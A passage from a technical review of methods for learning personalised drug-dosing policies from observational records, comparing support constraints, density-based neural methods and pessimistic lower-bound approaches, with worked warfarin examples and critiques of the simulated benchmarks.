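If these are the only two possibilities, the restriction has the lower average regret as long as the chance of the second is below about 36%. An analyst has to estimate that chance from information outside the records. The calculation also counts a point lost to a harmful dose the same as a point of missed benefit. A clinician who considers harm worse would accept the restriction even at a higher chance of the second possibility. Analysts in other fields might prefer the opposite policy. Schweisthal and colleagues mention that a marketing company may deliberately target poorly supported regions to win new customers.

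Bertsimas and McCord's method penalises uncertain options instead of excluding them. Its regret bound depends only on the uncertainty at the best option, so poor estimates elsewhere do not weaken it. However, the bound gives little assurance if the best dose was rarely tried.

Some tests of dosing methods are designed so that the best dose is among the common ones. In the benchmark that Bockel-Rickermann and colleagues examined in most detail, the dose each patient is most likely to receive is also the best one for that patient. They report that Schweisthal and colleagues assign doses the same way. Keeping to common doses can hardly exclude the best dose in such a simulation, so good results there don't show that it wouldn't do so with hospital records.

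Too much caution can also fail to bring recommendations closer to the data. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers gradually increased the penalty on unfamiliar actions. At first the policy succeeded more often and chose fewer actions outside a well-supported range. Beyond a certain point it succeeded less often, and its choices came no closer to that range.

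### Why clinicians may have avoided a dose

Rasmusen's model of a manager choosing between a familiar project and a new one shows how the reason for a dose's rarity affects the choice. The manager knows the familiar project's value, s, but has only a noisy estimate for the new one. If the values of new projects and the errors in estimating them are both normally distributed, the new project is worth adopting only if its estimate exceeds

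s + (σ²ₑ / σ²ₙ)(s − m)

Here m is the average value of new projects, σ²ₙ is the variance of those values, and σ²ₑ is the variance of the estimation error. The extra margin grows with the noise in the estimate and with how far new projects fall short of the familiar one on average. It shrinks as the values of new projects vary more.

In the example of the 500 patients, 6 mg is the familiar option, with a value of 63. Suppose the true values of rare doses vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. If rare doses average 53, then 8 mg needs an observed mean above 68 and 10 mg needs one above 83, and both fall short. If rare doses are on average as good as 6 mg, each needs only a mean above 63, and both pass. Smith and Winkler recommend a similar adjustment, which combines each estimate with prior beliefs about its likely value. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where those beliefs should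 come from. A minimum count doesn't require such beliefs, but it rejects a rare dose however good its results look.

**Known harm** is the best reason to exclude rarely tried doses. Schweisthal and colleagues point out that clinicians rarely prescribe certain drug combinations because they are unsafe, and that cancer drugs taken with warfarin can harm patients. If a dose is rare for this reason, its average value is probably well below that of common doses, and excluding it loses little benefit. The few patients who did receive it may also have been unusual, perhaps because all other treatments had failed, which makes their outcomes a poor guide to how other patients would respond.

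When a dose is rare because of **habit**, its rarity is much weaker evidence about its value. If clinicians in one hospital give 6 mg because their teachers did, 8 mg may be just as good or better. A policy learned from their records would preserve the habit, even though nobody had a medical reason for it. Adding records from hospitals with different habits could supply the missing data, if the patients are comparable.

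A higher dose may work better but be rare in old records because it was expensive or required more nursing time. A restriction based on those records would keep excluding it after the price falls. However, the patients who received it may have been wealthier or treated in better-equipped hospitals, and if the records omit those differences, the dose will look better than it is.

**Novelty** is harder to judge. Rasmusen's case for caution requires the familiar option to be better than a randomly chosen alternative, but a new dose chosen for its trial results isn't random. Those results may justify using it before hospital records contain enough patients who received it. Rasmusen also notes that trying new options can be worthwhile when a decision-maker can learn their value quickly and reverse the choice. A policy learned only from old records can't do this, and if clinicians follow its advice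 to avoid the new dose, the records may never contain enough patients to change that advice.

A dose can be rare in the records because few patients need it, even if it is the usual treatment for those patients. For example, people with some uncommon gene variants need very low doses of warfarin. Requiring a minimum number of records for each dose across all patients could exclude these low doses and push the people who need them towards dangerously high ones. Counting only within the genetic group avoids this mistake, but every dose may then fall below the minimum. The system needs a fallback for such cases because it has no well-supported dose to recommend.

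### Why a reliable estimate is not enough

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, use an identity to separate the accuracy of an estimate from the quality of the choice. Regret equals the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds that option's true mean, minus the amount by which the same estimate exceeds the best option's true mean. For 10 mg in the original example, the regret is 20 − 6 = 14. Correcting the estimate after the choice would lower both amounts equally and leave the regret at 14.

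With the restriction, the analyst chooses 6 mg and expects 63 when the true mean is 64. The estimate is equally accurate whether the true mean at 8 mg is 58 or 72, but the regret is zero in the first case and 8 points in the second. The restriction therefore gives the analyst good reason to trust the estimate for the chosen dose, if there is no hidden confounding and the model has the right shape, but it does not rule out that an excluded dose would have been better.

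The estimate also covers only the outcome the analyst chose to measure. Robertson and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin E in premature babies that stopped early, after about half of the planned participants, because the vitamin reduced bleeding in the skull. A later review found that vitamin E increased the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the trial had not detected. A dosing policy trained only on bleeding could likewise recommend a harmful dose, however many patients in the records had received it.

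## A constrained learning method for dose combinations

Counting the patients at each dose worked in the 500-patient example but fails with two drugs on continuous scales and dozens of covariates. Schweisthal and colleagues designed their 2023 method for this situation. They train one neural network to predict the outcome of any dose combination and another to estimate how often clinicians gave that combination to similar patients. A third network learns to recommend the combination with the best predicted outcome among those that clinicians gave often enough.

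### Predicting the outcome of a combination

If an ordinary network receives covariates and doses as a single list of inputs, the doses may have too little influence on its predictions. With 4,000 gene measurements and two doses, for example, the doses are only two of 4,002 inputs. VCNet, an earlier network for single doses, avoids this by making its weights change with the dose. Schweisthal and colleagues extended this idea to dose combinations in DCNet.

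The first part of DCNet compresses the covariates into a shorter list of numbers. The second part, the prediction head, turns those numbers into a predicted outcome, and each of its weights is a function of the doses. For doses t₁ and t₂, a weight is

η(t₁, t₂) = Σⱼ Σₖ βⱼₖ · ψⱼ(t₁) · ψₖ(t₂)

The functions ψ are splines, smooth curves that each cover part of the dose range, and training sets the coefficients β. The model multiplies splines for different drugs, which is called a tensor product. If one spline covers high doses of drug A and another covers high doses of drug B, their product is above zero only when both doses are high. Its coefficient can therefore represent harm that occurs only in that case, which adding a separate curve for each drug could not do.

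The published settings use five splines per dose, which gives 25 products for two drugs, 125 for three and almost 10 million for ten. For tests with many drugs, the researchers therefore used several heads that each handle three doses, assuming that few drugs interact at once.

Training minimises the squared error on the recorded outcomes and counts every patient equally. For a single dose, *Weighted Spline-Expanded Networks with Distributional Balancing for Continuous Treatment Effects* (Liu, Park and Chen, 2026) instead weights patients so that the dose becomes nearly independent of the covariates. The aim is to estimate the average effect of every dose, including doses that some kinds of patient seldom received. Schweisthal and colleagues argue that such corrections would be counterproductive for a restricted policy, since they make the network give more weight to doses the policy can't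 choose. The argument is plausible, but they did not compare DCNet with and without the weights.

They also compared DCNet only with other neural networks. On one benchmark with simulated doses, Bockel-Rickermann and colleagues found that xgboost, which combines many decision trees, had an error of 1.14, compared with 1.43 for VCNet and 2.85 for a plain network. However, xgboost could not simply replace DCNet, because trees predict in steps and the third network needs a smooth prediction to learn which way to move a dose.

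### Estimating how common a combination is

The second network is a conditional normalizing flow. It starts from a standard normal variable z and stretches it into a dose with a reversible function whose shape depends on the patient's covariates. For one drug, the density of dose t is then

f(t, x) = φ(z) · |dz/dt|

Here φ is the standard normal density, and the function maps z to the dose t. For the rare genetic group described earlier, the function could be t = 2 + 0.5z. A dose of 2 mg corresponds to z = 0, where φ is about 0.4. Since 1 mg covers two units of z, the density at 2 mg is about 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 per mg.

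A straight-line function like this one always produces a normal curve. Schweisthal and colleagues instead use splines, which stretch some parts of the scale more than others and can produce densities that are skewed or have several peaks. A density with two peaks is useful if, for example, half of the clinicians favour low doses and the other half high ones. For two drugs, the network multiplies the density of the first dose by the density of the second given the first, so it can represent clinicians' habit of lowering one dose when they raise the other. Training adjusts the function until the recorded doses are as probable as possible.

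A kernel density estimate could replace the flow, but it compares each query with the stored records. Evaluating the flow is fast regardless of the number of records, which matters because the method recomputes densities for each batch of patients throughout training.

The flow still estimates a conditional density, so a high value can be based on very few patients. The value also depends on the dose's units. *An End-to-End Pipeline for Causal ML with Continuous Treatments* (2026), which covers financial decisions, lists flows among its density estimators but then calculates the probability that the treatment falls within an interval. That probability has no units, but the analyst has to choose the interval's width.

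### Searching among the permitted combinations

With both networks trained, the problem is to find the policy π that maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ μ̂(π(xᵢ), xᵢ) subject to f̂(π(xᵢ), xᵢ) ≥ ε for every training patient i

The researchers calculate the fitted density of the dose combination each training patient received and set the threshold ε at the 5th percentile of these densities.

The 500-patient example has separate doses, so the share of patients on each dose can serve as the density. From the rarest dose to the most common, 2, 8, 100, 150 and 240 patients received each dose, giving shares of 0.004, 0.016, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.48. With patients sorted in this order, the 25th marks the 5% point and has a share of 0.2. Using that share as the threshold permits 2, 4 and 6 mg, and the policy picks 6 mg, the true best dose. At the 1% point, the threshold would be 0.016 and the policy would pick 8 mg. Above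 the 52% point, only 4 mg would remain.

Schweisthal and colleagues train a policy network that maps covariates directly to doses, because they consider solving this problem separately for each new patient too slow for intensive care. Speed is a weak reason with two drugs, since a search in steps of 1% of each dose range covers only 10,201 combinations per patient, but with ten drugs it would cover about 10²⁰.

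Networks learn by gradient descent, small adjustments that reduce a loss, and this procedure can't enforce a strict limit directly. The researchers therefore give each training patient a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, an adjustable penalty for breaking the constraint. The policy network's parameters θ are set to minimise the following loss while the multipliers are set to maximise it:

−(1/n) Σᵢ [ μ̂(πθ(xᵢ), xᵢ) + λᵢ · ( f̂(πθ(xᵢ), xᵢ) − ε ) ]

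The published formula has a minus sign in front of λᵢ, which would reward the network for choosing rare combinations. This is presumably a misprint, since it contradicts the constraint.

Training alternates between descent steps on the network and ascent steps on λᵢ. Suppose the threshold ε is 0.5 and the network recommends a combination with a density of 0.2. The shortfall of 0.3 adds 0.3λᵢ to that patient's loss. A descent step changes the network to improve the predicted outcome and reduce this penalty. If the density is still below the threshold, the next ascent step increases λᵢ, which gives the penalty more weight and moves later recommendations further towards common doses. Once the density exceeds 0.5, the ascent steps reduce λᵢ towards zero, until that patient's loss depends only on the predicted outcome.

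If a patient's density never reaches ε, no combination is permissible. The method always outputs a combination, so the multiplier keeps growing and pushes the recommendation towards the most common one.

Descent can get stuck at a poor solution, so the researchers train the policy network five times from random starting points. They keep the run with the highest total predicted outcome on a separate set of validation patients, counting zero for any patient whose recommendation falls below the threshold. This rule can select a policy that breaks the constraint. With 100 validation patients, a run that satisfies the constraint for every patient and has an average predicted outcome of 3.8 scores 380. A run that breaks it for three patients and averages 4.0 for the other 97 scores 388, so the rule selects that run.

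The rule also depends on where zero falls on the outcome scale. If an analyst scored each warfarin dose as the negative of the distance between the patient's INR and the target, no outcome could be above zero, so a forbidden dose would count as at least as good as any permitted one. An analyst who noticed this problem could fix it by adding a constant to all outcomes.

### Tests with simulated doses and outcomes

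Schweisthal and colleagues tested the method on two datasets that combine real covariates with simulated doses and outcomes, so the best dose for every patient is known. One has 33 covariates for 5,476 ventilated patients, taken from the intensive-care records in MIMIC-IV. Its two "doses" are respiratory rate and tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath. The other has the activity of 4,000 genes in 9,659 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, and its doses are for two chemotherapy drugs.

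Researchers trained the networks on 64% of the patients, used 16% for validation and measured regret on the remaining 20%. They also ran each outcome network with an unconstrained policy.

| Outcome network | Ventilation, unconstrained | Ventilation, constrained | Genes, unconstrained | Genes, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.78 |
| VCNet | 2.13 | 0.07 | 3.64 | 0.06 |
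| DCNet | 2.81 | 0.04 | 2.52 | 0.03 |

The simulated clinicians had a regret of 1.21 on the ventilation data and 1.06 on the gene data. The unconstrained DCNet policies therefore did worse than the clinicians whose decisions they learned from, while the constrained policies were nearly optimal.

The outcome represents the log-odds of survival. For a patient whose best possible score is 4, which corresponds to a 98% chance of survival, losing 2.52 points would reduce that chance to 81%, while losing 0.03 points would leave it at 98%.

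Without the constraint, choosing among the five runs made DCNet's results worse. On the ventilation data, the selected policy had a regret of 2.81, compared with an average of 2.07 over all five runs. On the gene data, its regret was 2.52, compared with an average of 0.94. This is the optimizer's curse again, because the run with the highest predicted value can be the one that relies most on prediction errors. With the constraint, the five runs had almost identical regret.

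Part of the improvement comes from a weakness in DCNet, because the researchers report that its splines make very wrong predictions where data are sparse. The constraint is therefore especially valuable with this network, and the fall from 2.81 to 0.04 does not indicate how much it would help another one. On the ventilation data, the plain network did as well without the constraint (0.02) as with it (0.03), although this depended on which run the researchers selected. Its five unconstrained runs had an average regret of 1.44.

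### Repeating the tests

Those figures come from one division of the patients into training, validation and test sets. The researchers repeated the whole procedure on five different divisions. The table gives the mean regret of the selected policies and its standard deviation across the divisions.

| Outcome network | Ventilation, unconstrained | Ventilation, constrained | Genes, unconstrained | Genes, constrained |
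|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.553 ± 0.990 | 0.748 ± 1.516 | 0.832 ± 1.067 | 1.080 ± 1.542 |
| VCNet | 2.715 ± 0.938 | 0.033 ± 0.027 | 3.169 ± 0.588 | 0.044 ± 0.017 |
| DCNet | 2.512 ± 0.787 | 0.025 ± 0.021 | 2.048 ± 0.775 | 0.025 ± 0.010 |

DCNet again performed well with the constraint, which helped VCNet nearly as much. The plain network was less dependable than the first test suggested. On the ventilation data, the plain network's constrained policies had an average regret of 0.748, with a standard deviation twice as large. Since regret can't be negative, one of the five divisions must have had a regret above 3, and the others must have been fairly close to zero. An analyst with real records would have only one dataset and no way to measure regret, so they could miss such a failure.

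On the gene data, the plain network's average regret was 0.25 higher with the constraint than without it. This difference is small compared with the variation between divisions, so it doesn't show that the constraint did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

The researchers then made the doses harder to model. For each drug, they randomly drew a patient's dose from either a cluster around the best dose or a second cluster at higher doses. Constrained DCNet policies had an average regret of 0.077 on the ventilation data and 0.014 on the gene data. Without the constraint, average regret was 0.713 and 0.260, much lower than in the standard test. This drop would be expected if sparse data cause the errors, because the second cluster adds data on higher doses.

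Other tests varied the number of drugs and how tightly doses clustered. The constrained policy had low regret throughout and hardly varied between runs, whereas the unconstrained one varied widely.

### In the simulator, common doses are the best doses

All of these tests share a design choice that favours the constraint. The simulator first calculates the best dose of each drug for each patient:

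best dose = 0.2 + 0.05s

The dose is a fraction of the maximum, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the patient's covariates. The simulator then draws the dose the patient received from a distribution that peaks at the best dose. Schweisthal and colleagues describe this as a realistic setting in which clinicians are already partly informed but could still improve.

The best combination is therefore always the most common one for that kind of patient, so the results can't show how much the constraint worsens outcomes when clinicians' typical choices are wrong. A rule that recommended the most common combination without using outcome data would have zero regret.

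The test of tighter clustering has the same limitation. As the doses cluster more tightly, overlap gets worse, but the simulated clinicians also get closer to the best dose. At the extreme, every patient already receives the best combination, so no method can improve on the clinicians' choices.

The formula also leaves little to personalise, because every patient's best dose is between 20% and 25% of the maximum. Another published comparison shows this effect. It tested a policy that had perfect knowledge of the outcomes but could use only a few evenly spaced levels of each drug. With three levels, its regret was 3.32 on the ventilation data and 2.94 on the gene data. This fell to 0.96 and 0.95 with four levels, and to 0.05 and 0.06 with five.

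The researchers cite this as evidence for treating doses as continuous. But five levels spaced evenly from zero to the maximum include 25%, which is the best available level for every patient. The best policy using only those levels would therefore give everyone the same combination and come within 0.03 points of the learned policy. A test of personalised dosing needs patients whose best doses differ much more than these patients' doses do.

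The simulator also includes almost no interaction between drugs. In its formula, the interaction changes the outcome by at most about 0.04 points, while the best and worst combinations for a typical patient are about 4 points apart. Ignoring the interaction would by itself cause a squared error of no more than 0.002. VCNet's squared error in well-supported regions was 0.558 on the ventilation data and 0.406 on the gene data, so most of it must have another cause. Schweisthal and colleagues attribute DCNet's advantage over VCNet to modelling the drugs jointly, but these tests can't establish that.

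The simulator contains good doses that almost nobody receives. Its dose-response curve is a repeating wave with another peak at 87% to 92% of the maximum dose. In the standard setting, fewer than one patient in 3,000 receives more than 80% of the maximum dose of a given drug, so the constraint rules this peak out. This does not worsen the result, because moving both drugs to that peak would lower the outcome by about 0.03 points. If the move had instead raised the outcome by a full point, the constrained policy would have had a regret of about 1, and the experiment would have measured the loss caused by the constraint.

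A follow-up paper, *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this. Its method, PolicyLift, chooses between kinds of text, such as styles of news headline, instead of doses. The headline simulator can make past decisions favour the third-best of four strategies. In one example setting, the past system used that strategy 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so the most common strategy was not the best. But in its other two tests, PolicyLift forbids only options with a probability below 3%, and at that threshold the best strategy would still be available. A stricter test would make the best option rare enough to be forbidden.

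### Poor predictions within the permitted region

The constraint limits the policy to combinations with enough data, but the outcome network still has to rank them correctly. In the simulator, a patient whose best dose is 22.5% of the maximum for both drugs would lose about 3 points at 45% of both. The constraint permits this combination, although it is far worse than what most patients received, because its density is about a seventh of the peak and the 5% threshold is at roughly a twentieth of the peak.

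The plain network seems to have failed in this way on the gene data. Its average squared error within the well-supported region was 0.374, compared with 0.006 for DCNet. Schweisthal and colleagues explain that it flattened the dose-response surface and missed the peak, an error that restricting the search can't correct.

An analyst could have seen a warning in advance by comparing the models' prediction errors on the gene data. DCNet's squared error was 0.257 and the plain network's was 0.438, while even a perfect model would have an error of 0.25 on new patients from the same source because of random noise in the simulated outcomes. Analysts can also compare models on held-out records with real data, since this requires only recorded outcomes, although they won't know how much of the error is noise. The comparison can still miss failures. On the ventilation data, the plain network's error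 of 0.293 looks acceptable, yet its constrained policy failed badly on one of the five divisions.

### Choosing the threshold

The 5% threshold is a rule of thumb, and the researchers acknowledge that it is subjective. They can't tune it on real records because that would require the true outcomes of doses that patients didn't receive. Choosing the threshold that gives the highest estimated value would undo the constraint, as choosing the minimum count that way did in the 500-patient example.

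They instead tried several quantiles in the simulator. The five runs differed more at some thresholds and tended to differ less at lower ones, but the selected run had low regret in every setting. Because the best combination is also the most common, this analysis can hardly detect the harm from a threshold that is too strict. It supports the 5% rule only for settings where typical practice is already close to the best.

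Like Bao and Schomaker's 95% region, a fixed quantile does not account for the number of records. In the ventilation training set of about 3,505 patients, roughly 175 received combinations that the method would exclude.

PolicyLift avoids some of these difficulties by sorting actions into eight categories. Its threshold is then a probability, and a clinician can discuss what "at least 3% of past decisions in similar cases" means. *Doubly Robust Fusion of Many Treatments for Policy Learning* (2025) likewise pools treatment levels with similar effects, which gives each group more patients. For doses, either approach would obscure differences within a category, and small differences can matter for a drug like warfarin.

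PolicyLift's tests also show that such a threshold can keep a policy close to past practice. In one simulation, the category the constrained policy chose already accounted for about 91% of past decisions, so the policy could do little more than make the usual choice every time. Even with the simulator's true categories, it improved on past decisions by only 0.044, to a value of 0.649.

### New patients

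Each multiplier belongs to one training patient. For a new patient, the policy network calculates a dose combination from the covariates, and the published procedure doesn't check its density. If the network has learned the constraint well, most recommendations for patients similar to those in the training data will satisfy it, but a patient with unusual covariates could receive one that violates it.

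The flow can calculate the density of a recommended combination almost instantly, so the system could easily check each recommendation and withhold any with a density below ε. For two drugs, it could also directly search all the combinations permitted for the patient. Neither option helps if the density estimate is wrong, which is most likely for patients unlike those in the records.

New patients can also differ as a group, for instance when another hospital adopts the policy. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Continuous Treatment with Observational Data* (2025) trains dosing policies to perform well across a range of populations that resemble the recorded one. It leaves the case of an unknown dose density to future work, but the density is unknown in hospital records. Dose combinations involve both continuous treatments and large numbers of covariates, and according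 to *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025), work on either often doesn't address poor overlap specifically.

Some methods stay close to current practice without a density threshold. *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2023) raises or lowers each patient's existing probability of treatment instead of assigning a treatment, so it doesn't need the overlap assumption. For continuous treatments, *Policy learning for localized interventions from observational data* proposes small adjustments to the treatment a patient would otherwise receive, since outcomes are easier to predict near existing observations. A hospital using this method would ask the clinician for a planned dose, then suggest a slightly higher or lower one. But if the clinician plans an unusual dose, the suggestion would still be close to it, and the records may contain few similar patients who received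 such doses.

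## Penalising uncertain doses instead of excluding them

A support constraint can treat two similarly documented doses very differently. If it requires at least 30 patients, an analyst uses the mean for a dose with 30 patients without adjustment and ignores a dose with 29. The analyst can instead lower each dose's estimate according to how uncertain it is, then choose the dose with the highest result. Researchers call this pessimism. Conservative Q-learning applies a similar idea to repeated decisions.

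### Ranking doses by a lower bound

The simplest pessimistic rule ranks doses by a lower confidence bound, which is the observed mean minus a multiple of its standard error. With a multiple of 1.64 and normally distributed errors, the bound for any one dose is below the true mean in about 95% of datasets.

| Daily dose | Patients | Observed mean | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
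| 2 mg | 100 | 51 | 2.0 | 47.7 |
| 4 mg | 240 | 60 | 1.3 | 57.9 |
| 6 mg | 150 | 63 | 1.6 | 60.3 |
| 8 mg | 8 | 66 | 7.1 | 54.4 |
| 10 mg | 2 | 70 | 14.1 | 46.8 |

The rule picks 6 mg, the true best dose, although it forbids no dose. Any multiple from about 0.56 to 8.8 gives the same result. A smaller multiple selects 10 mg, and a larger one selects 4 mg, the most common dose.

### Penalising distance as well as noise

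Bertsimas and McCord extended this rule to continuous doses and many covariates. They measure outcomes as costs, so lower is better. For a patient with covariates x, their method chooses the dose t that minimises

ĉ(t, x) + λ₁ · s(t, x) + λ₂ · b(t, x)

The predicted cost ĉ is an average of past patients' costs, with weights wᵢ that depend on how relevant each patient is. The second term penalises noise, using the standard deviation of the prediction, s = √(Σᵢ wᵢ²σᵢ²), where σᵢ² is the variance of patient i's cost. The third term penalises possible bias, using b, the weighted average distance from the patient and proposed dose to the past records used in the prediction. If the expected cost changes by at most L per unit of distance, the bias can't exceed L × b.

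Both penalties are needed because a model can make a precise prediction for one dose from patients who mostly took another. Suppose a decision tree puts everyone in the 500-patient example who took more than 5 mg into one group. The group has 160 patients, 150 of whom took 6 mg. The tree predicts the group's average outcome, 63.2, for both 6 mg and 10 mg, with the same standard error of 1.6, so the noise penalty can't distinguish them. But the group's recorded doses are on average 0.15 mg away from 6 mg and 3.85 mg away from 10 mg. The true means in the example change by at most 5 points per mg, so with L = 5 the bias penalty is about 0.8 points for 6 mg and 19 points for 10 mg, and 6 mg is clearly better.

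For linear models, Bertsimas and McCord set the bias penalty to zero, partly to keep the computation manageable. The noise penalty alone does not protect against a model with the wrong shape. The straight line fitted earlier to the 500 patients has a lower bound of 68.9 at 10 mg and 61.6 at 6 mg, so the pessimistic rule would still recommend 10 mg.

### What the regret theorem guarantees

Bertsimas and McCord prove a limit on regret that involves uncertainty at the best dose, t*, but at no other dose. If λ₁ = 2√ln(2K/δ) and λ₂ = L, then with probability at least 1 − δ

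regret ≤ (2/γ) · ln(2K/δ) + 4 · s(t*, x) · √ln(2K/δ) + 2L · b(t*, x)

For a decision tree, γ is the minimum number of patients in each final group, and K grows with the numbers of groups and drugs. The theorem assumes that there is no hidden confounding, that costs lie between −1 and 1, and that the outcomes used for predictions did not also determine the tree's groups. Even if K were only 1,000, a 95% guarantee would require a λ₁ of about 6.5, much more than the 1.64 in the example.

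They also give an example in which the penalty helps because there are many uncertain options. One option has a known cost, and m others have noisy costs and m recorded trials each. The known option is equally likely to be better than all the noisy ones by 1 or worse than all of them by 1. With four noisy options and a noise standard deviation of 1, choosing the lowest average cost is wrong about 4.4% of the time, compared with 1% when the smallest penalty they consider is added. Without the penalty, one misleadingly low average among the four is enough to cause a mistake, whereas with it, mistakes happen mainly when all four look worse than they are, which is less likely.

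### The warfarin experiment

To test the method, Bertsimas and McCord used the warfarin consortium's records of 5,410 patients whose correct stable dose was known. They trained on 4,000 patients and tested on the other 1,410. Simulated clinicians chose doses according to body mass index, with a random variation of 8 mg a week. The recorded response was the difference between the given and correct doses, plus noise with a standard deviation of 20 mg, capped at 40 mg in either direction. The researchers repeated the simulation 100 times.

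With all 4,000 training patients, the penalties reduced the mean squared dosing error by 2.2% for a decision tree, 8.6% for a random forest and 0.5% for a linear model. All three improvements were statistically significant. The tree improved most when it was trained on the fewest patients. Because the simulated clinicians ignored genes and age, their usual dose was often wrong for the patient. This makes the test more informative than one using the simulator of Schweisthal and colleagues, where the most common dose was always best. However, the gains are modest, and the simulation had no hidden confounding.

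### Choosing a whole policy by its lower bound

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, apply the penalty to policies instead of individual doses. Their method selects the policy π̂ that maximises

V̂(π) − R(π)

where V̂(π) is a doubly robust estimate of the policy's value and R(π) is a limit on its error. The limit must hold for every candidate policy at once. If it does, and π* is the best candidate, then

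V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − R(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2R(π*)

The first and last steps use the error limit, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest penalised value. Regret is therefore at most 2R(π*), no matter how poor the estimates for other policies are.

A greedy learner, which maximises V̂(π) without a penalty, has no such protection. Its regret can be split into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

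The first part is the error for one fixed policy. The middle part is never positive, because the greedy learner picks the policy with the highest estimate. The last part is the error for the selected policy, which may have been selected because of that error, as in the optimizer's curse. Nobody knows in advance which policy will be selected, so a guarantee has to cover the worst-estimated candidate.

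In the 500-patient example, all five observed means happen to be within 1.64 standard errors of the true means. The pessimistic rule's regret is therefore at most 2 × 1.64 × 1.63, or 5.4 points. The bound for the greedy rule must also allow for the error at 10 mg, which raises it to 25.9 points. The actual regrets are 0 points for the pessimistic rule and 14 for the greedy rule.

A multiple of 1.64 would cover all five doses in only about 59% of datasets. Covering all five in 95% of datasets requires a multiple of about 2.57. The required multiple grows with the variety of candidate policies, because having more candidates makes a large chance error more likely.

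Jin and colleagues calculate R(π) by multiplying a term based on how often clinicians gave the recommended treatments by β. Up to logarithmic factors, their regret limit is proportional to 1/√(C*n), where C* is the lowest probability with which clinicians gave any patient the treatment that π* recommends. An earlier guarantee for greedy learning replaces C* with the lowest probability of any treatment for any patient. In the example, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.004, which makes the greedy limit almost nine times as large.

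The guarantee also holds when the best treatment was rare. The learned policy's regret is at most the regret of any other candidate plus twice that candidate's error limit. If 8 mg were the best dose, the policy would still do almost as well as 6 mg, or better, provided the estimate for 6 mg was accurate.

However, the published constants make β too large for a dataset of ordinary size. For five fixed doses, 500 patients and 95% confidence, β must be at least 55. On a 100-point outcome scale, the method would then choose 4 mg only because it is the most common dose. It would take about 53,000 patients to bring the regret limit below the full width of the scale. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest choosing β by cross-validation, which means learning policies on part of the data and comparing their estimated values on the rest.

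### Simulations and 33 real datasets

In their simplest simulations, Jin and colleagues compared five options without covariates, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. When the best option made up 90% of the records, the greedy learner often missed it because a rarely recorded option had done well by chance, while the pessimistic learner did much better. When the best option made up 10% of the records and the second-best made up 80%, both methods tended to miss the best, but the pessimistic learner found the second-best. When all five options were equally common, the methods performed about the same.

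Further simulations had ten options and two covariates. Pessimism helped most when the best options were common and the others became increasingly rare. When the data alternated between favouring good and bad options, a small penalty helped but a large one could worsen performance. Both methods performed poorly when the best options were rare, and pessimism had no clear advantage.

The researchers also used 33 real classification datasets. They treated each label as a treatment, gave a reward of 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other, added noise, and let an algorithm choose which labels to try. Pessimistic learning, with β chosen by cross-validation, did better than greedy learning on many of the datasets, especially when the algorithm could try some labels very rarely. The two methods performed similarly when the algorithm had to keep trying every label fairly often. Because the treatment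 choices were simulated with known probabilities, these tests are not evidence about hospital records.

### Pessimism assumes that a good option was common

Jin and colleagues prove that no method can have a substantially better worst-case guarantee than theirs, but only among problems where clinicians gave the best policy's treatments with at least a stated probability. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) drop that condition and fix only the number of records for each option. Pessimistic rules, greedy rules and even optimistic rules (which add a bonus for uncertainty) then have the same worst-case regret up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, the best option may have the fewest records, and pessimism can't help to find it.

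According to Xiao and colleagues, the pessimistic rule does well if at least one good option has many records. The optimistic rule does well if all the bad options have many records, because their estimates are then accurate enough for the rule to reject them. If the only doses clinicians tried often were bad, the pessimistic rule would choose one of those, while the optimistic rule would choose a better dose that was rarely tried.

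They argue that the condition for pessimism is easier to satisfy than the one for optimism. Suppose three of five options, chosen at random, have plenty of data and the other two have one record each. Pessimism then has a better regret bound than optimism in at least 90% of cases. But clinicians do not choose the common doses at random, so the argument's strength depends on why they avoided the rare ones.

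Optimistic rules are common in online learning, where an algorithm can try an uncertain option and correct itself. In the 500-patient example, adding 1.64 standard errors would select 10 mg, with an upper bound of 93. Bertsimas and McCord point out that their method instead penalises uncertainty because an offline learner cannot explore.

### Hospital records do not include treatment probabilities

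Jin and colleagues' guarantee requires the analyst to know the behaviour policy. This is realistic for a randomised trial or a website whose software logs the probability of each choice, but not for hospital records.

The analyst can estimate these probabilities, but the estimates are least accurate for rare doses. Two of the 500 patients took 10 mg, which is consistent with a true probability from about 0.05% to 1.4%. The corresponding weight on each patient ranges from about 70 to 2,000. Both the estimated value and its penalty depend on that weight, so the penalty is unreliable for rare doses, where it matters most.

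Jin and colleagues expect that extending their method to unknown probabilities will be difficult. Standard theory shows that errors in estimated probabilities become negligible by assuming overlap everywhere, which is the assumption they wanted to avoid. More recent work has not removed the problem. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) allows estimated probabilities but still assumes overlap.

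Bertsimas and McCord's method relies on a suitable outcome model and a limit on how quickly outcomes change with the dose, rather than on these probabilities. The records can't fully confirm that the model is suitable or that the limit holds. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) also bases its caution on outcomes. It collects all the treatment effects that are statistically plausible given the data and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across those effects. This works only if the set of effects includes the true one.

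Optimising the average outcome may also be wrong for a drug that occasionally causes severe harm. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) applies the penalty to the estimated distribution of outcomes, which lets an analyst optimise certain measures of risk. Its upper bound on the resulting loss again depends only on the estimation error for the best policy.

### Clipping extreme weights

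An older way to control rare treatments is to limit the weight that any patient can have. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, replace each inverse-probability weight with

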